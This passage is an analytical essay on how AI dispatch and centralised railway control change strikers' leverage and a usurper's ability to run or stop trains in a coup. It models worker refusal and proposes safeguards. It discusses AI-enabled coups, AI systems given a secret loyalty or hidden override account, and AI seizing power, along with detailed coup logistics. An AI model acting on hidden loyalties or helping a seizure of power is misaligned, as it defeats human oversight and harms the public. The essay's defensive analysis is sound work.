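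Railway managers expect much the same order. Princeton Consultants' *AI in Rail 2024-2026* (2026) surveyed senior North American executives, of whom 48% expected AI to have a great impact on inspection and monitoring by 2028, 45% on predicting maintenance needs and 38% on scheduling and routing. Four-fifths expected jobs to change, but only 3% felt prepared for it. These are also forecasts, collected by a firm that advises railways on AI, and a great impact on scheduling might only mean better advice for the staff who do it.

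If this ranking is roughly right, leverage will move from dispatchers and signallers to repair workers. They are hard to replace at short notice because they are numerous and spread out, but trains can keep running much longer without them than without dispatchers or signallers.

### Replacing a railway that has stopped

Strikers would also lose leverage if passengers and freight could easily go another way. Arranging replacement buses and taxis is often slow and manual, according to Europe's Rail, and AI could speed that up, but it can't supply the vehicles. Line 1 of the Paris metro carries about 750,000 people a day. If each bus carried 60 people and made 15 trips a day, replacing the line would take more than 800 buses on streets that are already full. Driverless buses would remove the need to find drivers, but they would take up just as much road.

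Freight has a similar problem. Britain runs more than 600 freight trains a day. If each carries 1,000 tonnes and a lorry takes 25, replacing them all would mean 24,000 lorry journeys a day. In the spring of 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat, though it soon put an observer back there at the truck manufacturer's request. A service like this suits long motorway journeys in good conditions. It could help an employer move urgent goods during a strike, but the employer would need the lorries, and permission to use them, before the strike began.

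Driverless lorries could do more to weaken solidarity, because they will cross any picket line that doesn't physically block the road. Human drivers can refuse to carry goods that strikers would normally have moved, as the construction workers at Cape Kennedy refused to cross the railway strikers' picket line in 1964.

Ports are further ahead. At the most automated terminals, such as those in Rotterdam and Shanghai, driverless vehicles carry containers between the quay and the stacks, where automatic cranes store them. People in an office supervise the cranes and take over difficult lifts. As on Line 1 in Paris, the port needs fewer workers, but each remaining worker can stop more of the operation.

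Air traffic controllers look safest from replacement for now. AI4REALNET is testing software that redraws the sectors of airspace controllers manage, but only in simulation and with people choosing between the options. The FAA is short-staffed and could use the help, but an aircraft can't stop in the air while someone works out what the software has done. Centralization has already begun, though, and since 2021 controllers for London City Airport have worked from screens in Hampshire, more than 100 kilometres from the runway.

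### What unions have bargained for

American dockworkers have come closest to a veto over automation. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days over pay and automation. Its new contract, which runs to 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and allows some semi-automated cranes in return for guaranteed jobs. The telegraphers asked for something similar in 1957 and didn't get it. The dockworkers had an advantage because ships can't easily avoid an entire coast.

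The Teamsters union, which represents lorry drivers, strongly supported a California bill to require a trained person on board heavy driverless lorries. The legislature passed it twice, but the governor vetoed it in 2023 and 2024. Railway conductors have done better with the federal two-person rule, perhaps because it preserves an existing practice.

Many transport unions are still working out what to ask for. *Public transport drivers tease out how to respond* (Tranum, 2026) reports that about two dozen bus, train and tram drivers met in Dublin in September 2026 for a seminar on automation run by their union, SIPTU. Ireland's transport department said it had no current plans to automate the city's buses, trams or trains. That gives the drivers a valuable chance to negotiate while the services still depend on them, as RATP's drivers did on Line 1.

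Union Pacific's promise to Norfolk Southern's dispatchers would cover layoffs caused by AI, but it doesn't limit what the software may do. To keep their leverage, dispatchers would need a clause requiring a qualified person to approve any change to a train's order or route before it takes effect. A company might accept such a clause without giving up much today, while most of its software only gives advice. There seem to be no reports of a railway union asking for one.

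## Does seizing a control centre replace persuading the workers?

Someone who once had to win over thousands of railway workers now seems to need only to seize a control centre. A dispatcher who has to approve each change to a train's route can refuse a usurper as well as an employer, but a usurper can put soldiers in the room. In August 1917 railway workers obstructed General Kornilov at station after station, and he had too few soldiers to guard them all. Network Rail plans to control nearly all of Britain's trains from 12 buildings, and a few dozen soldiers could probably occupy any one of them in minutes.

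### The case for seizing the machinery

The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte made an early version of this argument in *The Bolshevik Coup d'Etat and Trotsky's Tactics of Insurrection, 1917*, part of a book he published in 1931. He argued that control of a modern state depended on its technical services, not its palaces and ministries. In his account, Trotsky captured Petrograd with about a thousand men, who went for the power stations, telegraph office, gasworks and railway stations and at first left the government alone. For ten days beforehand, small unarmed groups had walked through such buildings to memorise their layout. Other Bolshevik leaders objected that an insurrection needed a general strike and that the unions were against them. Trotsky answered that the chaos in the city would serve the same purpose as a strike. When the railwaymen and telegraph clerks did stop work, Malaparte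 writes, it was too late, because Lenin was already in power.

Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (1968, revised 2016) turned the idea into a handbook for plotters. In his plan, their teams seize the few facilities they need and disable the rest. One cooperative technician can sometimes silence a radio station that would otherwise take an assault team. It matters little to the plotters whether they control transport or it stops working, as long as their opponents can't use it.

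Both men still assumed that somebody would work the machinery. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar drop that assumption in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Anyone seizing power has always needed other people to carry out orders, and those people could refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group or even one person might take power without them.

This argument is strong for railways, because centralization has put many of the people a usurper needs in one room, where he can watch them, and AI dispatch may eventually replace them.

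### The people behind the seizures

Malaparte's own figures weaken his argument. The squads that took Petrograd's Moscow station consisted of 25 Latvian soldiers, two sailors and ten railwaymen. Railway officials were among the 160 men sent to the Warsaw station, and every station squad had a telegraphist to control movements on the lines. Trotsky still used railway workers, whom he had recruited beforehand.

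Malaparte is also an unreliable witness. Trotsky publicly ridiculed the book, including the conversations with Lenin that it attributes to him. Although the Bolsheviks held the stations, they did not control the network, and within days of the seizure the railwaymen's union forced them into talks about sharing power by threatening to stop the trains. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the railwaymen acted too late.

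Malaparte's chapter on the Kapp Putsch of 1920, *Wolfgang Kapp*, has a similar problem. Malaparte says the putschists made a fatal mistake when they forgot to seize Berlin's main power plants and railway stations. Yet Arnold Brecht, who escaped from the city by train, remembered that they had taken every main station except one. Malaparte himself reports that Kapp asked his own engineers and skilled workers to repair the technical services, but the strike had already spread too far. Soldiers who tried to force people back to work achieved only bloodshed, so seizing more buildings would mostly have given Kapp more machinery that nobody would operate.

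Luttwak is more careful in *The Strategy of the Coup d'État*, another chapter of the handbook, where he explains that plotters only appear to win by "seizing a few buildings". The difficult part comes earlier, when they win over some of the armed forces and make sure the rest won't intervene. He thinks the Russian railway union played a decisive role in defeating Kornilov, and advises plotters to deal with such organisations, and if necessary their leaders, before they start. That advice would make little sense if holding the control points were enough.

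The American political scientist Gene Sharp based his theory of resistance on the idea that rulers depend on the obedience of the people they rule. In *The Anti-Coup*, Sharp and Jenkins write that occupying a railway yard doesn't give a usurper control of that part of the transport system if the workers and managers won't run the trains as ordered. They think a coup with neither legitimacy nor cooperation may "die of political starvation".

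Their best transport example is the French generals' revolt of April 1961. The generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria, but to succeed they had to replace the government in Paris. Airmen loyal to the government flew two-thirds of the transport planes out of Algeria. Other pilots blocked airfields or pretended that their planes had broken down. The generals held the city and had some of the best troops in the French army, but they had lost most of their means of getting those troops across the Mediterranean. The revolt collapsed within days.

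Sharp and Jenkins's claim about the railway yard depends on managers as well as workers refusing to cooperate. In Florida in 1963, supervisors restarted freight trains eleven days after nearly everyone else walked out. They were working for their lawful employer, but a usurper whom senior railway staff liked could presumably get similar help.

Transport workers may also matter less than soldiers, because a usurper can't hold a control centre without troops who obey. When hard-line officials tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, most workers ignored Boris Yeltsin's call for a general strike. The coup still failed, largely because military and KGB commanders refused to attack the Russian parliament.

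### A simple model of refusal

If N people decide independently and each complies with probability p, a train that needs all of them runs with probability p to the power N. If each person is 95% likely to comply, a train that needs 60 people has about a 5% chance of running, while one that needs five has a 77% chance.

That comparison favours the usurper with a control centre, but it assumes that people decide independently, which they don't. It also ignores that threats may change their minds and that a usurper may bring his own staff. The table changes one assumption at a time.

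| Assumption | Chance with 60 people | Chance with 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions, each 95% likely to comply | 5% | 77% |
| Shared mood, with the same average | 49% | 86% |
| Threats raise each person to 99% | 55% | 95% |
| The usurper's own staff fill four posts | 6% | 95% |

To model a shared mood, suppose there is a 90% chance that the staff broadly accept the new ruler, in which case each is 99% likely to comply, and a 10% chance that they broadly oppose him, in which case each is 60% likely to comply. Each person's average chance of complying is still about 95%, but refusals now tend to happen together. Concentrating control then helps him much less, because even a long chain of people usually works when the staff accept him. If everyone always acted alike, the number of people would make no difference.

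Real workers probably decide more like this than independently. According to a review in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Naunihal Singh thinks that people in a military coup tend to choose the side they believe most others support. Alexander Bublikov's telegram of February 1917 worked partly because everyone on the railway knew that everyone else was reading it. A modern control centre may also run the screens and loudspeakers at hundreds of stations, so someone who seized it could announce a victory he had not yet won. But unlike Bublikov's stationmasters, staff and passengers could check the news on their phones.

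Threats work better on a small group than the table suggests. Suppose each member of a hostile staff is only 50% likely to comply, and a soldier standing over them raises this to 90%. With five people, the chance of running the train rises from 3% to 59%. With sixty, it reaches only 0.2%, and the usurper has to guard people along the whole route instead of in one room.

But a threat may produce only the appearance of obedience. The railwaymen at Luga handed over locomotives when General Krymov threatened them in 1917, knowing that the line ahead was blocked. In a control centre, a signaller could put a signal back to red and blame a faulty track circuit. An officer who doesn't understand signalling couldn't tell, because a real fault looks much the same on the screen. An expert could, and one expert there can check the work of several signallers, whereas Krymov would have needed one at every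 station.

The number of people a journey needs matters most when a usurper has to replace staff. Four qualified helpers can fill nearly every post on a journey that needs five people, but hardly matter on one that needs sixty. A usurper planning to seize a control centre would therefore gain most by first persuading a few signalling managers to join him, much as Trotsky's squads recruited railwaymen.

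### Four railways compared

Suppose a usurper wants to send troops 300 kilometres by rail. The figures below are rough and are again based on the assumption that each person decides independently and is 95% likely to comply.

- On a railway worked by telegraph and train orders, operators eight miles apart would make about 23, plus two dispatchers. Each train needs two crews of five.
- A modern American CTC line has two dispatchers for the route and two crews of two for each train.
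- A British line run from a large operating centre has ten signalling posts, an electrical control operator and one driver per train.
- An unattended line has four people in its control room. It is a metro, so the journey is much shorter.

| Railway | People for one train | Chance it runs | People for ten trains | Chance all ten run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train orders | 35 | 17% | 125 | 0.2% |
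| CTC with drivers | 6 | 74% | 42 | 12% |
| Large operating centre with drivers | 12 | 54% | 21 | 34% |
| Unattended line | 4 | 81% | 4 | 81% |

A usurper who seizes one control centre may still have to persuade eleven people. The British line needs more people at desks than the American one, even though its control centre is larger, because its traffic is denser and each signaller covers less track.

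With ten trains to run, crews greatly outnumber dispatchers and operators on the train-order and CTC lines, while the British line needs about as many drivers as people at desks. The figures in the last column are too low for the lines with drivers, because a usurper doesn't need any particular driver. If each of ten drivers at a depot is 20% likely to agree, the chance that at least one does is 89%. Signallers are harder to replace, since only a few people are qualified on each stretch of line. A usurper who needs two or three trains can probably find the drivers, but one who needs fifty must win over a large part of the workforce.

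Unattended train lines are the easiest to control but the least useful for moving an army. A metro can't carry tanks, and Rio Tinto's driverless trains run only between mines and ports. A new ruler might still value a working metro because it would get civil servants to their offices and make the city look normal.

The number of people also grows with time. In the next table, each column adds to the one before it.

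| Railway | For an hour | For a week | For a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train orders | Dispatcher, operators on the route, train crew | Other shifts, track gangs, staff who supply coal and water | Repair shops, coal suppliers |
| CTC with drivers | Dispatcher, train crew | Relief dispatchers and crews, signal maintainers | Track workers, locomotive workshops, fuel suppliers |
| Large operating centre with drivers | Signallers on the route, electrical control operator, driver | Relief signallers and drivers, signalling, power and radio technicians | Track workers, train workshops, planners |
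| Unattended line | Operators who leave the system running | Relief operators, mobile staff, power and network technicians | Train workshops, software and parts suppliers |

How much a usurper needs maintenance workers depends on whether the aim is to seize power or to consolidate it. Time's *How to Seize a Country*, an article on Luttwak's handbook, says an average coup lasts about 13 hours once it has started. Sharp and Jenkins say that successful coups usually take 48 hours at most. Most maintenance workers who simply stay at home will have no effect by then. They matter more afterwards, when the new ruler has to feed cities and keep industry supplied. Sharp and Jenkins argue that every coup needs such a period of consolidation, even if nobody resists.

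Maintenance workers can stop trains quickly if they are willing to sabotage equipment. At Vyritsa in March 1917, railwaymen stopped General Ivanov by removing parts from the switches. Automation does little to prevent such sabotage, although fewer people who know which parts to remove now work beside the line.

### Inside a captured control centre

Soldiers who seize an operating centre capture only the shift on duty. Each post has about five qualified signallers, so roughly four out of five are elsewhere. If nobody relieves the captured shift, the usurper can make them carry on, but they will get tired and make mistakes. One shift may be just enough for a coup that lasts 13 hours. But he needs at least twenty people to keep ten posts open for several days, even with 12-hour shifts. If each is 95% likely to comply, the chance that all twenty do is 36%, compared with 60% for a single shift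 of ten.

The interlocking normally prevents him from using the panel to send his troop train through a junction that another train is using, and he needs that train's driver to move it. He could order his own driver to ignore red signals and switch off the automatic brakes, but someone would still have to set and secure the points by hand. At 20 miles per hour, the American limit for running past failed signals, the 300-kilometre journey would take more than nine hours, which might still be fast enough if the line were clear.

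A usurper's opponents have a simpler task because they only need to stop him. Railway staff elsewhere could try to transfer control to a backup site, if it has qualified signallers. They could also cut the captured centre's communications with the line. At least some signals would then stay red, and nobody could run a normal service. A government may well accept that to keep him from using the railway.

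A usurper who wants trains to stop, however, doesn't need to persuade any railway workers. If he has enough troops in the capital and is worried only about regiments loyal to the government arriving from elsewhere, he can turn off the current or cut a cable. During Józef Piłsudski's coup in Poland in 1926, Luttwak writes, much of the action revolved around the railways, but no troops arrived by train in time to decide the outcome. Each side could easily block the other's trains but couldn't make sure that its own got through.

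Stopping only the trains carrying loyal troops is harder than stopping every train, because the usurper has to know which trains they are and needs signallers who will hold those and let the others pass. If every train stopped, millions of passengers would notice, and troops could still come by road or air. Luttwak expects railways to matter little in most modern coups, partly because events move too quickly.

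Seizing a control centre can replace persuading the workers if the aim is to stop trains, though lineside sabotage could often do the same. To run trains, a usurper still needs people to cooperate, but he may need only a dozen or so, most of them in one room, and only for a day. This leaves significantly less protection than in 1917, when he would have needed people at every station along the route. It does not help him much to govern the country afterwards, because that takes far more trains and people.

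### When software does the desk jobs

If AI dispatch replaced the ten signallers and the electrical control operator on the British line, leaving one supervisor and the driver, the chance of running one train would rise from 54% to 90% on the same assumptions. For ten trains it would rise from 34% to 57%, and nearly all the remaining risk of refusal would come from the drivers. If the drivers were replaced too, a usurper could run the trains until something broke, provided that the software accepted his instructions.

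Ordinary dispatching software has nothing in it that would block orders from people who had seized a control centre. DB InfraGO's assistant, for example, searches for the plan with the least delay, given each train's priority. If a later version could act on its own plans, anyone able to enter a troop train and give it top priority could get it moved. The software has no information about who is on board or why, and it would delay a trainload of loyal soldiers if that reduced the total delay.

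Such a system would block the usurper's orders only if somebody had added a rule to do so before the coup. The supplier could limit what any one user may order, and the railway could require a second person to approve unusual trains. A regulator could make both compulsory. Once the coup had begun, system administrators could cancel the usurper's access and network technicians could disconnect the software from the signals, so he would have to persuade them instead. There might be only a handful of them, and some might work for a supplier in another country, beyond the reach of his soldiers.

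Software that checked only whether an order came from an authorised account would block outsiders, but it would still carry out a minister's orders. Sharp and Jenkins note that some coups are led by a president or prime minister who falsely claims an emergency and suspends the constitution. Those orders would come through the proper channels. Software that tried to accept only lawful orders would have kept carrying out the Tsar's in 1917, because Bublikov had no clear legal authority when he took over the railway ministry.

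AI would also remove unplanned refusal. The workers who blocked the line with timber wagons in August 1917 didn't need detailed orders, and the Cossacks changed their minds because people argued with them through the train windows. A rule in a dispatching system covers only the situations its designers thought of, and a crowd at the station can't persuade software to disobey. The few people who wrote the rules would have decided years earlier when the system should refuse, leaving no such decision to the many people who now make it on the day.

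Those few people could also abuse their position. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty to one person or group. A dishonest engineer at a railway supplier could do something cruder, such as hiding an account that can override everyone else's.

Usurpers face this risk too. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who use AI to take power will have to trust it, and can't easily use humans to keep it under control. The comment concerns AI that might seize power for itself and is far more capable than train-planning software. But even on a railway, a commander without his own experts couldn't tell whether someone had altered the software to send his trains to the wrong place.

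### Safeguards and what they cost

Governments have long accepted some loss of efficiency to protect themselves against coups. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their rulers against their own armies, and how this weakened their forces. A railway would face a similar trade-off, since anything that makes it harder for a usurper to run trains is likely to make it harder for legitimate operators too.

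Dividing control is the most direct safeguard. A railway could require two centres to approve every long-distance troop train, so that seizing one would not be enough. But this conflicts with the usual purpose of a second centre, which is to take over when the first fails. Suppose each centre is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the other. The line would be closed for less than an hour a year if either centre could run it alone, but for about seven days a year if it needed both.

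A sensible compromise would be to let either centre run the normal timetable, but require both to approve unusual trains or changes to the software's priorities. A usurper who held one centre could still move soldiers on ordinary passenger trains, but not their heavy vehicles.

Keeping trained staff at stations, with equipment to take control away from the centre, would restore some of the protection that railways had in 1917, because a usurper would again have to deal with people all along the line. Britain has roughly 16,000 kilometres of railway, so one post every 12 kilometres, with five people to cover each, would need about 6,700 staff. At £50,000 each, they would cost some £330 million a year, more than the £250 million Network Rail hoped to save annually by closing its signal boxes. No government will pay that much to guard against a coup it doesn't expect. Staffing only the main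 junctions would cost far less and be much easier to justify, because the same people could keep some trains moving after a cyberattack or network failure.

Local staff don't always protect the lawful side, though. In 2022, Belarusian station staff could keep trains moving by telephone after saboteurs damaged the signals, which made it easier for the government to continue helping Russia's army.

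Automatic refusal costs almost nothing to run but would produce false alarms. Software that checked 1,000 unusual requests a day and wrongly refused one in a million would block about 37 legitimate requests over a century, in a country that might have one coup attempt or none. Staff would get used to overriding it, and would probably override it during a coup as well. The software would be safer if it passed suspicious requests to a second person, ideally in another building, instead of rejecting them.

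Sharp and Jenkins propose a law requiring all transport workers to refuse a usurper's orders, make the system unusable to him and use it to help the resistance. In the model, this should make workers more likely to refuse together, because each would know that all the others had the same duty. A frightened signaller could also cite the law as a reason for refusing. They also suggest exercises in which civilians practise resisting an imaginary coup.

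Workers would have to decide within minutes who the usurper was, which would be difficult because in the first hours of a coup there may be two governments, each calling the other illegal. A signaller who guesses wrong could go to prison whichever side wins. A broad duty to make the railway unusable could also endanger passengers, and ministers might be tempted to use a loyalty law against strikers. A narrower law could require staff to hold any military train until a second authority, such as the speaker of parliament or a senior judge, confirmed the order. It could also guarantee the jobs and pay of workers who refused in good faith. However, the army might then have to wait for confirmation in a real emergency.

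Sharp and Jenkins don't expect legal barriers alone to stop determined plotters. They praise Thailand's 1997 constitution, which gave people the right to peacefully resist an unconstitutional seizure of power, but add that it would need further laws and preparations to be effective. In September 2006 the Thai army seized power and abolished the constitution.
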